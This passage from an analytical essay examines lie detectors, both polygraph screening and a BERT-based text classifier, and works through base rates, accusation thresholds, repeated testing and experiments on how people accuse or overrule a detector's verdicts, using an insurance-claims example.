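If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed lie, the handler should accuse only when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Even when half the statements are lies, a flag from the example detector falls far short of that threshold, and a flag from the 90% detector falls just short. A flag from the example detector would justify an accusation without other evidence only if more than 85% of the people in the group were liars. An insurer that accused customers at a precision of 8% would be acting as if a missed lie were at least 11 times as bad as a false accusation.

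The rule can also set the threshold for a detector that gives scores. At a base rate of 5%, there are 19 honest statements for every lie. If a false accusation is considered ten times as bad as a missed lie, a score justifies an accusation only if it is more than 10 × 19, or 190, times as common among lies as among truths. A lower base rate raises this number, so the threshold must be stricter.

F and M are hard to choose. The National Research Council advised against a formal cost-benefit analysis of polygraph screening because there is no scientific scale for comparing things like laboratory morale with a slightly better chance of catching a spy. That is a good reason not to treat ten to one as a measurement. But an institution's threshold implies a ratio even if the institution declines to choose one, and stating the ratio at least lets other people object to it.

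If an agency doesn't deliberately set a threshold, the choice may fall to whoever reads the results. The National Research Council found that US agencies had little awareness that they were choosing a threshold. It cites a study in which six experienced interpreters rated the polygraph charts of 15 guilty and 15 innocent people on an eight-point scale. With the same cutoff, the share of innocent people flagged would have ranged from 27% to 76%, depending on the interpreter.

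### Screening the same people again

Security staff may take regular polygraph tests, and a customer may make several claims. Each test is another chance for a mistaken flag. If the mistakes are independent, an honest person's chance of getting at least one flag in k tests is 1 − (1 − f)^k, where f is the chance of a mistaken flag on a single test. For the example detector, this is 47% after one test, 72% after two and 85% after three. For the 90% detector, it rises from 10% after one test to 41% after five.

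Even with a strict threshold, false positives accumulate when tests are repeated. In the spy calculation, only 39 of 9,990 loyal employees would fail each test, but about 750 would fail at least once over 20 annual tests.

Mistakes about the same person are often not independent, however. An employee whose heart races in every interview may fail every time. The expected number of mistaken flags is the same as if the mistakes were independent, but they fall on fewer people, who collect several each. Three flags on one file provide little more evidence than one if they all come from the same nervous temperament, even though they look like strong confirmation. An institution that keeps old flags should not count them as separate pieces of evidence unless testing has shown that they are independent.

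### A second detector with the same blind spots

Requiring two detectors to agree can remove many mistaken flags if the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose an insurer runs a second 90% detector on everyone the first one flagged. If their mistakes are independent, 405 of the 450 flagged liars remain, along with only 95 of the 950 honest people. Precision rises from 32% to 81%. If the insurer instead runs both detectors on everyone and accepts a flag from either one, it catches 495 liars but also flags 1,805 honest people, and precision drops to about 22%.

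The gain from requiring two detectors to agree depends on how independent they are, as the National Research Council points out. Two text detectors may both react to a lack of detail, and an honest driver with a poor memory would then fail both. If the second detector flags half of the honest people whom the first one flagged, instead of a tenth, 475 honest people are flagged by both and precision is 46%. If it flags exactly the same people as the first, precision stays at 32% and the insurer gains nothing by paying for the second detector.

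At least one US agency follows a positive polygraph result with a second, somewhat different polygraph test. Changing the questions may help with a misunderstanding, but it does little for someone who is afraid of the machine. Checking the repair invoice is more useful than analyzing the statement again because the date on the invoice doesn't depend on the person's memory or pulse.

The insurer can measure the overlap before buying by running both detectors on statements known to be true and counting how many of those flagged by the first are also flagged by the second.

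### When nobody knows the base rate

An insurer first has to decide what counts as a lie. According to *Contextual considerations for deception production and detection in forensic interviews*, most people lie only a little, while a small group lies a great deal. Rounding up the price of a stolen phone is therefore probably much more common than inventing the theft. The National Research Council likewise expected that far more employees had let classified information slip, for instance to a partner, than had spied.

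The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to investigate a random sample of claims. If investigators find lies in 10 out of 200, the base rate is probably between 3% and 9%. The example detector's precision would then be between 5% and 15%. This range is wide, but all of it is far below 91%, so the insurer already knows not to accuse people based on a flag alone. Investigators will miss some well-prepared lies, so the true base rate may be somewhat higher than this estimate.

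Where a random sample is impractical, known cases can provide a lower limit for the base rate. Investigators found fraud in roughly 1.4% of the claims assessed by the Veritas platform, so the base rate among those claims was at least about that high. For espionage, the National Research Council suggested starting with the 139 Americans known to have spied between 1940 and 1994. An analyst would add estimates of the spies whose capture stayed secret and of those who were never caught, then divide by the number of people with access to critical information. The number never caught is partly guesswork, but the council considered the base rate very low even if there were ten times as many serious cases as the press reported.

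In principle, the base rate equals (share of statements flagged − f) / (s − f). With the example detector, though, an estimate made this way is very sensitive to small errors in f. Suppose the true base rate is 5%, but the detector flags 45% of the insurer's honest customers instead of the 47% measured in the test. The formula then gives a base rate slightly below zero.

When the base rate remains very uncertain, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a plausible range of base rates. In one example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, its precision is 47.6%. If only 0.1% are attacks, the defence can interfere with no more than 0.1% of legitimate interactions to keep about the same precision.

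The paper also suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common. A commission on FBI security similarly proposed limiting polygraph tests to the staff who could do the most damage. The National Research Council replied that testing fewer people reduces the total number of mistaken flags but not an honest employee's risk of failing once tested. It added that each positive result would be just as likely to be wrong, which is true only if spies are no more common in the smaller group. An insurer that screens only expensive claims should therefore check that lies are more common among them.

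### What an inquiry costs honest people

A supplier can object that these figures exaggerate the harm because a flag only starts an inquiry. The National Research Council advised that if agencies use polygraph screening at all, a failed test should only trigger a detailed investigation and should not be the basis for a personnel decision. This is much better than treating the flag as a verdict, but someone still has to count the resulting inquiries.

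At a base rate of 5%, the example detector leads to 4,471 inquiries into honest customers and 404 into liars, or about 11 honest customers for each liar. If each inquiry takes the customer three hours of finding documents and answering questions, honest customers spend more than 13,000 hours in total. The insurer also pays for the handlers' time.

Inquiries also make mistakes. Even if they exposed every liar and wrongly condemned only 2% of the honest people they examined, there would be 89 false accusations alongside 404 correct ones, a precision of 82%. That is too low if a false accusation is considered ten times as bad as a missed liar.

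The cost rule also applies to starting an inquiry, with F now the cost of investigating an honest person. The chance of a lie is 8.3% after a flag from the example detector and 1.9% after a pass. If every inquiry reached the right answer, investigating flagged customers but not the others would make sense only if F were between about a fiftieth and an eleventh of the cost of a missed lie. If F were lower, the insurer should investigate everyone. If it were higher, a flag would not justify an inquiry.

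When an airport X-ray shows a suspicious object, an officer can open the bag to find out what it is. The National Research Council found no comparable follow-up for a failed polygraph, since nothing can quickly show that a loyal employee is not a spy. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. According to the commission on FBI security, whose findings the council quotes, the officers were in "practical suspension" while their cases remained open, sometimes for years, and the effect on morale was devastating.

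A long enough inquiry can also make a mistaken flag look correct. Among the first 2,000 people in the Energy Department's screening programme, 85 showed significant responses. All 85 then admitted minor security infractions, and some officials took this as proof that the test was highly accurate. But the National Research Council had repeatedly heard that almost everyone with a security clearance had committed at least one such infraction. It pointed out that to interpret the admissions, the department would have needed to question people who passed the test just as it had questioned the 85. If those people had admitted just as much, the admissions would not have been evidence that the test worked.

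## How a lie detector changes accusation and trust between people

The estimates in the previous section assumed that handlers act on every flag or on a fixed share of them. In practice, people may follow a flag, ignore it, or accuse someone the detector passed. Von Schenk and colleagues trained that section's example, a text detector, to find out what people do with its advice.

### Why people rarely accuse

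People who can barely tell lies from truths have good reason to keep their suspicions to themselves. A false accusation stigmatizes an honest person as a liar, and others may hold the accuser responsible for the damage to that person's reputation. von Schenk and colleagues suggest that people avoid both harms by rarely accusing anyone. According to truth-default theory, they often don't become suspicious in the first place.

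A detector could lead to more accusations by providing information about who is lying or by giving the accuser something to blame. Good information should direct accusations towards liars, whereas an excuse would make it easier to accuse anyone.

### An experiment with 2,040 judges

In the experiment, 986 people recruited online first described a real plan for the days ahead. Each then wrote a false statement about another participant's activity, which they did not intend to do themselves. For example, one participant listed the computer parts they had ordered, and another pretended to be building a computer for a new side business. Participants earned £2 if a later participant believed their false statement. Two research assistants checked the quality of the texts, leaving 1,536 statements, half of them false, from 768 people.

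The detector was a version of BERT, an open-source language model from Google. The researchers trained it on four fifths of the statements and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that each statement was tested once. It classified 66.86% of the statements correctly.

In May 2023, 2,040 people in the United States acted as judges. Each read one statement from a set of 255 true and 255 false ones, and chose "truth" or "lie". They knew that half of the statements were lies, and a correct answer earned them 50p. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups of 510:

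- The first group had no detector and did not know that one existed.
- The second group always saw the detector's prediction.
- The third group could buy the prediction for 5p.
- The fourth group had the same offer, but anyone who accepted it learned that the prediction was unavailable and got the 5p back.

*Lie-detection algorithms attract few users but vastly increase accusation rates*, an earlier working paper by von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2023), includes the judges' instructions. Under these instructions, an accused author loses £2 whether or not the accusation is correct. The judge pays no penalty for accusing an honest author.

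These payments make "truth" an attractive answer even for a judge who doesn't believe the statement. A judge who has no idea whether a statement is true will earn 25p on average with either answer, but choosing "lie" takes £2 from a stranger. The judges without a detector accused only 19.22% of the authors, which fits the idea that people are reluctant to accuse, but they may have suspected some of the other 81% and still answered "truth".

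### Showing the prediction to everyone or only on request

Accusations rose to 30.39% when every judge saw the prediction and to 31.76% when judges could buy it. When judges were offered the prediction but did not receive it, the rate was 23.14%, slightly but not significantly higher than without a detector. Knowing that a detector existed was therefore not enough to make judges accuse much more often, at least in a session of about four minutes.

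The two groups that received predictions had similar accusation totals but used the detector differently. When the prediction was "lie", judges accused the author in 40.18% of cases if it had appeared automatically and in 84.91% if they had bought it. Judges in both groups mostly accepted a prediction of "truth", accusing only 13.04% of those authors when the prediction was automatic and 5.56% when they had bought it.

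Only about a third of the judges tried to buy a prediction. Von Schenk and colleagues attribute this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. The price is a simpler explanation. Following the detector every time would earn about 33p per statement, compared with 25p for guessing, so the average gain after the 5p fee is little more than 3p. Judges knew only that the detector was moderately better than the average human, and could reasonably have decided it wasn't worth buying.

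People who ask for advice may be the ones who would follow it even if they hadn't asked. Von Schenk and colleagues show that this could explain the results. Suppose that 30% of the judges who automatically saw the prediction would have bought it, and that they followed it as the buyers did. If the other 70% ignored it and accused at the usual rate of about 20%, the overall accusation rate after a "lie" prediction would be 39.5%, almost exactly the rate they observed.

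The explanation is an inference, because nobody asked these judges whether they would have bought the prediction. The total could also be the same if most judges gave the flag a little weight. But if the explanation is right, asking for a prediction doesn't itself make people more likely to follow it. An insurer that hides the score behind a button would then change which handlers see it, but not how each handler responds to it.

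### Do lie detectors multiply false accusations?

The accusation rates alone can't support the conclusion of Advanced Science News' *AI lie detectors lead people to make more false accusations, study finds* (2024), because more accusations could mean that judges accused more liars, more honest people, or both. The article's main table does not show how many honest people were accused, but readers can calculate this from its percentages.

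Without a detector, 19.22% of 510 judges made an accusation, which is 98 accusations. Of these, 40.82% were correct, so judges accused 40 liars and 58 honest authors. The same arithmetic for the other groups gives the following counts, which match the shares of lies caught that von Schenk and colleagues report in their supplement:

| | Liars accused, of 255 | Honest authors accused, of 255 | Share of accusations that are correct |
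|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 40 | 58 | 41% |
| Prediction offered but unavailable | 55 | 63 | 47% |
| Prediction always shown | 94 | 61 | 61% |
| Prediction sold on request | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Detector alone | 206 | 120 | 63% |

Judges who always saw the prediction made 57 more accusations than judges without a detector, 54 of them against liars. The number of honest authors accused rose only from 58 to 61, so this comparison does not support the headline. But the groups are small, and the true change in the false accusation rate could plausibly be anything from a fall of 6 percentage points to a rise of 9.

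When judges could choose whether to use the detector, they accused 79 honest authors, about a third more than judges without a detector did. If the detector had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The evidence is weaker if the comparison is with the group whose requests for the detector were not fulfilled. Judges in that group accused 63 honest authors, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

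The headline is most accurate for the 160 judges who bought a prediction. They made 93 accusations and got 93 verdicts right. Each liar they accused counts toward both totals, so they must have accused as many honest authors as they believed. They therefore accused exactly half of the honest authors they judged.

The fairest comparison is with judges who wanted a prediction but could not get one. According to the working paper, they accused 31% of honest authors and 25% of liars. Among people who wanted the prediction, receiving it raised these rates to 50% and about two thirds. A project page from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development gives similar results for an earlier version of the study from 2022. In that version, detector users' false accusation rate was 18 percentage points higher, and their rate of missed lies was 36 points lower.

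It is therefore fair to say that people who sought the detector's advice made more false accusations. "Multiply" would be too strong a word, because false accusations did not even double in any of these comparisons, and judges in every group accused fewer honest authors than the 120 whom the detector flagged.

### Who gets accused instead

The number of false accusations barely changed when everyone saw the prediction, but the detector probably changed which honest people judges accused. Without it, judges accused about 23% of honest authors. With it, they accused about 40% of all authors it flagged as lying and 13% of those it passed. If judges accused honest and lying authors with the same prediction at the same rate, a flag nearly doubled an honest author's risk of accusation and a pass cut it by almost half.

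A similar total of false accusations would be little comfort to the driver in the insurance example if the detector flagged her. An insurer that tracks only that total could also miss that the same kind of honest customer keeps getting accused. Human suspicion has patterns too, but different handlers may suspect different people, while every handler who uses the detector sees the same flag.

### How far the accusation rates carry over

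Futurism's *False Impressions* calls the 58% accusation rate among the detector's users "a massive spike". The rate is that high largely because the detector flagged about two thirds of the statements these judges read. If a stricter threshold flagged only 20%, and users still accused 84.91% of flagged authors and 5.56% of the others, they would accuse about 21% overall, hardly more than judges without a detector.

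The working paper makes the same point with a simulation that varies the detector's errors and the number of people who use it. If 90% of people used the existing detector, the simulated accusation rate would be above 50%. But this assumes that new users would follow the detector as closely as the third who chose to pay for it. When every judge was shown the prediction automatically, they followed it less closely, and the accusation rate was 30%.

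The share of statements that are lies also affects how many extra accusations fall on honest people. Half of the statements in the experiment were false, so an extra accusation was more likely to be correct than it would be where lies are rarer. Suppose handlers judge 10,000 claims, 5% of them lies, and accuse liars and honest people at the same rates as the judges did. Always showing the prediction would then add about 106 accusations against liars and 112 against honest customers. Making it available on request would add about 84 against liars and 782 against honest customers.

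These figures probably overstate the number of accusations, since handlers who know most customers are honest should accuse less often than judges who know half the authors are lying.

The Toulouse School of Economics lists the article by von Schenk and colleagues as revised on 10 June 2026 but does not say what changed. There seems to be no published correction.

Loconte and colleagues found a different reaction to flags in the closest later experiment, which used the car-accident, surgery and deadline statements described earlier. People departed more from the model's predictions as its stated confidence rose, especially when it predicted deception. People might therefore resist a detector most when it reports the highest confidence that someone is lying. In both experiments, people showed some reluctance to accuse on a machine's advice, but neither experiment tested insurance handlers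 or border guards, whose job includes being suspicious.

### Passing responsibility to the software

Nils Köbis, one of the researchers behind the 2024 experiment, says in Cosmos' *Lie-detecting AIs could make people accusative* that AI could become "an excuse for people to conveniently hide behind". An accuser who can point to a detector may feel less accountable and more distant from the person accused. Von Schenk and colleagues call this one plausible explanation for why judges who bought a prediction so often followed it. This remains a conjecture because they did not measure whether the judges felt less responsible.

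The experiment was also poorly suited to detecting this effect. Judges never met the people they judged, did not have to explain their decisions, and lost no more from a false accusation than from a missed lie, so they had little blame to pass on. A case handler has more blame to pass on, because a customer may complain or a supervisor may ask why she refused the claim.

The researchers asked judges how guilty they would feel about costing an honest author money. Judges who expected to feel guiltier were no more likely to buy a prediction, though they might have been if people wanted the detector as an excuse. Judges were more likely to buy if they thought the detector was better than the average human or than themselves, and less likely if they expected it to make many false accusations. Von Schenk and colleagues infer that people wanted accurate judgements as well as, perhaps, someone or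 something else to blame.

I give these answers limited weight because judges answered after learning whether their own verdict was correct. Judges whose purchased prediction had just helped them earn a bonus may have thought more highly of the detector, so the purchase could partly explain their belief in it rather than the other way round.

The results from Loconte and colleagues also count somewhat against the idea that people are looking for an excuse to accuse. A very confident flag should be the best excuse available, but people resisted those predictions most. They may still have felt that the accusation was their own. Loconte and colleagues discuss two possible reasons for the resistance, the negative social consequences of accusing someone and people's tendency to overestimate how well humans detect lies.

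An experiment could test whether people use the detector to shift responsibility by making some judges explain their accusations to the accused and letting others stay anonymous. If people do, the detector should increase accusations more among the judges who have to explain themselves. An insurer could run a similar test by requiring some claims handlers to sign refusals with their own reasons, letting others cite the detector's score, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

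### General suspicion

A detector might also affect how people treat those it has never flagged. von Schenk and colleagues suggest that frequent accusations could spread distrust and deepen the divide between groups that already distrust each other. They expect organisations to use detectors on outsiders first, for instance in negotiations with suppliers, because suspicion of outsiders is more acceptable. The practice could then spread to an organisation's own staff.

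These predictions concern changes over months or years, which the experiment could not measure because each judge read only one statement from a stranger. The researchers acknowledge that short online experiments are not well suited to finding effects that build up slowly.

In the experiment, judges who knew about the detector but did not try to buy a prediction accused about 20% of authors, much like judges who had never heard of it. Judges who received a prediction of "truth" accused fewer authors than judges without a detector did, so a detector could increase trust in the people it passes. This evidence covers only the first few minutes, and it is unknown whether that trust would last or whether people would come to distrust anyone who had not taken the test.

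### The insult of being tested

An honest person may resent a test of her honesty even if she passes it. The best-known evidence for this reaction comes from an experiment about work rather than lying. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired participants as a principal, who benefits from the work, and an agent, who chooses how much of it to do. The principal could set a minimum before the agent chose.

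Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum. When the researchers asked how they felt about it, most of those who had reacted negatively said they saw the decision as a sign of distrust. The principal's payoff did not consistently rise or fall as control increased. A minimum prevents the worst performance, but it can also discourage people who would have done more voluntarily.

People may react similarly to a lie detector. An insurer depends on customers to volunteer information, for example that the car already had a dent. A customer who feels accused may give shorter answers and help less. If the detector treats a lack of detail as a sign of lying, her resentment could make her next statement look more deceptive.

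But customers could react more or less strongly to a lie detector than to a minimum requirement. A lie detector leaves the customer free to say what she likes, so she may feel less controlled. But it tests her honesty directly, which could insult her more than a rule about effort. Customers might also mind less if the insurer screens everyone than if a handler singles them out. Kosfeld and Falk did not study these differences, so any estimate of the effect's size for lie detection is a guess.

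von Schenk and colleagues came close to measuring how people feel about the test. After half of the authors had written their statements, the researchers offered them the chance to pay 30p to keep the detector away from both. The article excludes the authors who paid and does not analyse their choice. Even a full count would have been hard to interpret, since every author had written one true and one false statement and could have been protecting the lie.

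A wrong flag could do more lasting damage than the test. A driver flagged this way over an insurance claim might stop trusting her insurer, and a claims handler who has cleared her might remain wary the next time she makes a claim. No published experiment seems to have measured trust between two people who go on dealing with each other after a lie detector has flagged one of them. Such an experiment would have to give each pair a reason to rely on each other again, then compare pairs in which the detector wrongly flagged one person with pairs in which it passed that person or never tested them.

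### Whether detectors deter lying

Detectors could also improve trust. If fewer people lie because they expect to be caught, everyone has more reason to believe what they hear. Along with his warning about mistrust, Köbis told UA Ruhr that the technology could promote honesty in communication and negotiations.

The 2024 experiment did not test deterrence, because the researchers told participants when to lie. Its results do show, however, that a detector would give people a reason to be honest only if liars were more likely to be accused than people telling the truth.

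A detector that gets more liars accused can still be a weak deterrent if honest people are accused nearly as often. Without the detector, judges accused 16% of the liars and 23% of the honest authors, so lying was safer. When judges always saw the prediction, they accused 37% of the liars and 24% of the honest authors. When they could request it, they accused 33% and 31%. If an accusation costs authors £2 whether or not they lied, lying cost on average only about 3p more than honesty when the prediction was available on request, compared with about 26p when judges always saw it.

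In *Experimental economics for machine learning*, Bershadskyy, Fiedler and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on lying but recorded the participants on video. People lied as much as they had in the original experiment, which had no monitoring. The researchers then used the recordings to train a lie detector, which reached 67% accuracy.

This suggests that monitoring alone does not make people honest. It does not show how people would behave if a detector judged them on the spot and a flag cost them money, because the detector was built from the recordings and could not have caught anyone during the experiment. The comparison with an earlier experiment is also less reliable than one between groups randomly assigned at the same time.

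In *Lie against AI*, Bershadskyy, Dinges and colleagues (2026) describe a more realistic test, a trading game in which sellers had private information and could sometimes gain by misreporting it to buyers over a video link. Sellers did lie, and buyers were not good at noticing. Buyers could pay to uncover the information in various ways, including with a lie detector the researchers had trained on such calls, but few did. Bershadskyy and colleagues consider overconfidence and algorithm aversion as possible reasons.

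A lie detector that buyers seldom consult does little to deter dishonest sellers, because it adds little to their risk of being caught. An insurer can avoid this problem by screening every claim, but the screening deters lying only if customers know about it and believe it can distinguish honest claims from dishonest ones. A customer who expects to be flagged whatever she says has no additional reason to tell the truth.

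## Leaving the final decision to a person

A common safeguard against mistaken flags is to let a person, such as the claims handler in the insurance example, decide whether to act on each flag.

One argument for leaving the final decision to a person is that people have information a detector lacks. Kleinberg and Verschuere (2020), in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance*, give the example of someone who claims to be flying to London and taking the Underground from Stansted Airport. The Underground doesn't run there, so a reader might become suspicious, while software that counts words would not detect the mistake. A current language model might well detect it too, but it could not use what a garage told the handler by phone unless somebody entered that into the system.

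A person can also answer for the decision. A supervisor can ask the handler why she refused the claim, and the driver can explain that she wrote her statement an hour after the crash. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) lists accountability, legal safeguards and quality control among the legal reasons for having a human monitor. A handler can provide accountability without being more accurate than the detector. But she provides little if she passes on the detector's verdict without thinking, because then she cannot explain the decision.

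### What sellers promise

Suppliers now present their products as aids to a human decision. When SensAI Veritas announced its checkpoint software in November 2026, its chief executive, Rafi Kaminer, said that it informs screening "while keeping consequential decisions in human hands". He told Biometric Update that the value of such technology "isn't that it decides anything" but that it gives the person who decides a more complete picture. According to Military Times, a Pentagon official in July 2026 called AI analysis of interviews "a force multiplier for our human investigators, not a replacement".

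These assurances matter a lot because the officer is supposed to supply the judgement that the software can't. SensAI Veritas's announcement says that officers log their overrides, but gives no figures on how often they overrule the software or how often they are right to do so. A log alone could show how often officers disagree with the software, but finding out whether they were right would require separate evidence of who was lying.

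### People free to overrule the software

Kleinberg and Verschuere tested whether people improve on a detector's verdicts. They collected 1,640 short statements in which writers either described their own most important plan for the coming week or pretended that a stranger's plan was theirs. The researchers trained a classifier on four fifths of the statements, using 93 categories of words and other language features, and kept the rest for testing.

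Next, 586 people judged the test statements on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive), with a bonus for each correct verdict. One group had no classifier, and their slider started at 50. A group with full control started at the classifier's score and could move the slider anywhere. A restricted group also started at the classifier's score but could move it by no more than 10 points. The researchers averaged about three people's ratings for each statement:

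| | Lies caught | Truths flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 76% | 40% | 69% |
| People alone | 24% | 22% | 50% |
| People with full control | 25% | 24% | 51% |
| People limited to 10 points | 60% | 26% | 67% |

People with full control did about as well as people who had never seen the classifier's score, and no better than chance. In the researchers' breakdown of 310 statements, people with full control reversed 51 of the classifier's 95 mistakes (54%) and 114 of its 215 correct verdicts (53%), so they were hardly any more likely to overrule the classifier when it was wrong than when it was right.

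Limiting the changes to 10 points prevented most of the damage but brought no improvement. The gap between 67% and 69% could be due to chance, and the AUC barely changed, from 0.75 for the classifier to 0.74 after the adjustments. People in this group mostly moved the scores towards "truthful". This had much the same effect as a stricter threshold for calling a statement deceptive, which an insurer could set without paying people to adjust scores.

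The classifier was more accurate than people on borderline cases, the 180 statements it scored between 40 and 60. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 55% for people with full control and 59% for those limited to 10 points. An institution that sent only its uncertain cases to human reviewers would not have improved its accuracy here.

However, these judges saw only short texts from strangers and, as Kleinberg and Verschuere acknowledge, may not have known enough to tell whether a plan was implausible. A claims handler who can check documents and make phone calls is in a better position to judge.

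### Telling people how good the detector is

People may have overruled the classifier so often because they didn't know how accurate it was. In a 2025 experiment, Loconte and colleagues had 373 participants each judge ten statements with the help of a detector, and told them whether it was right 54% or 89% of the time.

The researchers knew which statements were false and generated the fictitious detector's outputs to be correct at the stated rate. Each output was a score of up to 50 points towards "deceptive" or "truthful", with five levels of confidence from "indecisive" to "very confident". Participants then gave their own answer on the same scale, using a slider that started in the middle.

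Participants followed the more accurate detector more closely, but their adjustments to its scores still lowered its AUC from 0.90 to 0.76. The weaker detector's AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.57 after adjustment, a difference that could be due to chance.

Participants were much more willing to soften an accusation than to withdraw trust. They adjusted "deceptive" outputs by an average of 19 points toward the truthful end of the scale, but "truthful" outputs by only about 5 points toward the deceptive end. Knowing that the detector was 89% accurate reduced these corrections to 17 and 3 points, compared with 22 and 8 for the weaker detector.

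Overconfidence explains some of this. Participants compared themselves with the detector on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better). Even those who had the 89% detector averaged 5.95, slightly in their own favor. Participants who rated themselves more highly also departed further from the detector's outputs. Loconte and colleagues suggest testing whether people would rely on a detector more if they knew how poorly humans detect lies.

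Participants received no reward for correct answers, and an accusation had no consequences for the author. But Kleinberg and Verschuere paid their judges for correct answers, and those judges also failed to improve on the software.

### A confident score leaves more room to disagree

Loconte and colleagues found that people's judgments differed most from the accurate detector's when it made its most confident accusations. The researchers had expected people to follow it more closely when it was more confident. Their way of measuring disagreement may explain part of this result.

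A participant who ignores the detector and places every statement 15 points on the truthful side of the midpoint is 20 points away from an output 5 points on the deceptive side, and 60 points away from one at 45. Her disagreement with the more confident output is three times as large, even though she never looked at either. Disagreement would also grow with the detector's confidence for a participant who always goes halfway from the midpoint to the detector's score. She would be 2.5 points away from the weaker accusation and 22.5 from the stronger one, although the stronger one moved her much further towards accusing.

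The researchers also looked at the size of the disagreement regardless of its direction. It grew with confidence for "deceptive" outputs but not for "truthful" ones, which suggests that something other than the scale contributed. Truth bias could explain some of this difference, though. The participant who places everything at 15 on the truthful side is never more than 30 points from a "truthful" output of 45 or less.

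A better measure would be the share of flagged statements at each confidence level that participants judged truthful. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate it. For now, the evidence that people resist accusations more than reassurances is stronger than the evidence that a detector's confidence makes them less willing to accept its verdict.

### Fewer liars caught and fewer honest people accused

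Accuracy and AUC don't reflect how much worse it may be to accuse an honest person than to miss a liar. In the experiment by Loconte and colleagues, the AUC would have stayed at 0.90 if everyone had moved every score the same distance towards "truthful". It fell to 0.76, so people also mixed up the order of the scores. But the drop doesn't show how many honest people they would have accused.

The figures from Kleinberg and Verschuere do make this possible to estimate. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims, 5% of them lies, and the rates from their experiment apply:

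| | Liars accused | Honest people accused | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on every flag | 380 | 3,800 | 9% |
| People with full control | 125 | 2,280 | 5% |
| People limited to 10 points | 300 | 2,470 | 11% |

Giving people full control spares 1,520 honest customers from false accusations but lets 255 more liars through. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a missed lie, that is a large improvement, even though accuracy in the experiment fell from 69% to 51%.

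The improvement comes entirely from accusing fewer people. The precision of 5% is about the same as the base rate, so the people these judges accuse are about as likely to be lying as anyone else. At ten to one, the insurer would do even better by accusing nobody on this evidence.

A stricter threshold would be a better way to protect honest people. If the classifier's scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 24% of truths would still catch about 60% of lies, while people with full control caught 25%. The protection people provided also depended on their truth bias, which a handler whose job is to look for fraud may not share.

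### Seeing the score before or after judging

An insurer could ask claims handlers to form their own view before seeing the detector's score. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with criminal cases. In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness testimony and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave correct assessments in the first two cases and contradicted the testimony in the third.

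Judging the third case before seeing the system's wrong assessment led to better initial verdicts. Among people who judged first, 66% gave the rating that the testimony supported, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first.

Judging first did not protect the final verdict. Among people who judged before seeing the wrong assessment, the share with the correct rating fell from 66% to 43% once they saw it and could confirm or change their rating. Among people who saw the assessment first, 34% rated correctly, and the difference between 43% and 34% could be due to chance.

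Only 25 of the 150 people ended up agreeing with the wrong assessment, while 67 chose "medium". A handler who reacted similarly to a mistaken flag might not refuse the driver's claim, but she could open an inquiry that the statement alone would not have prompted.

A second experiment with 260 people used clearer testimony that made the right verdict easy to reach. Wrong assessments still affected people's judgments. When the testimony pointed to innocence, people who had seen the assessment rated the probability of guilt at 28 out of 100, compared with 18 for those who had not. Again, judging first made no reliable difference to the final verdicts.

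Neither experiment involved lie detection or professional judges. Agudo and colleagues modelled their procedure on RisCanvi, software that estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. According to a count they cite, officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classifies as high risk go on to reoffend. Officials may be deferring to the software, or it may be plainly right in most of the cases they see. They also have a practical reason to agree, since a second person has to approve any change to the risk level.

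Agudo and colleagues conclude that the person should probably decide first, with the software used as a second opinion, and that someone else should settle any disagreement. Their experiments did not include anyone in that role, so it is still unclear whether the arrangement works.

### Following too much and too little

Automation bias is following a machine's output when one's own evidence should have overruled it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error. Experiments on lie detection seem to show both. In Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment, judges with full control reversed most of the classifier's correct verdicts. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who had paid for a prediction usually followed its accusations, while people who were shown one without asking for it mostly did not.

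The buyers may already have been inclined to follow the detector. An experiment by Sele and Chugunova offers some support for this. They asked people to predict the maths results of American school students, with an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. Participants chose the source, but those who could adjust the estimates received one from the source they had not chosen 40% of the time. They adjusted 62% of the estimates from their chosen source and 65% of those from the other, and the size and accuracy of their changes did not differ reliably. This is only indirect evidence about lie detection, because all participants received advice and none had to accuse anyone.

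People can also follow a detector too much and too little at once. Suppose handlers act on half of all flags, chosen without regard to whether they are correct. They would ignore half of the correct flags and accuse half of the honest people the detector flagged. If they were trained to trust the detector more, they would catch more liars but also make more false accusations. Training them to trust it less would have the opposite effect. Neither kind of training would help them tell correct flags from mistaken ones, which the judges with full control failed to do.

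People can also be selective, in harmful ways, about when they follow an algorithm. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which participants used an algorithm that predicted reoffending. Participants were more likely to follow it when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Leaving the final decision to a person could therefore widen a small difference between groups in the software's results.

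The way others present a result can also make people rely on it too much. MIT Technology Review's *Lie detectors have always been suspect. AI has made the problem worse* (2020) describes how New Jersey police accused Emmanuel Mervilus of robbery in 2006. He offered to take a polygraph test to prove his innocence. His mother died in the days before the test, and he was distraught when he took it and failed. At his trial, the police lieutenant who had tested him called the polygraph a reliable "truth indicator" and said he had never seen a person who showed signs of deception turn out to be truthful. The jury convicted Mervilus, and the judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison. An appeals court later found that misplaced faith in the polygraph had swayed the jury.

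The jurors were free to disregard the polygraph, and they had other evidence to consider. But the lieutenant gave them no useful idea of how often honest people fail the test, and they needed that figure to weigh the result properly.

### When a person improves on the machine

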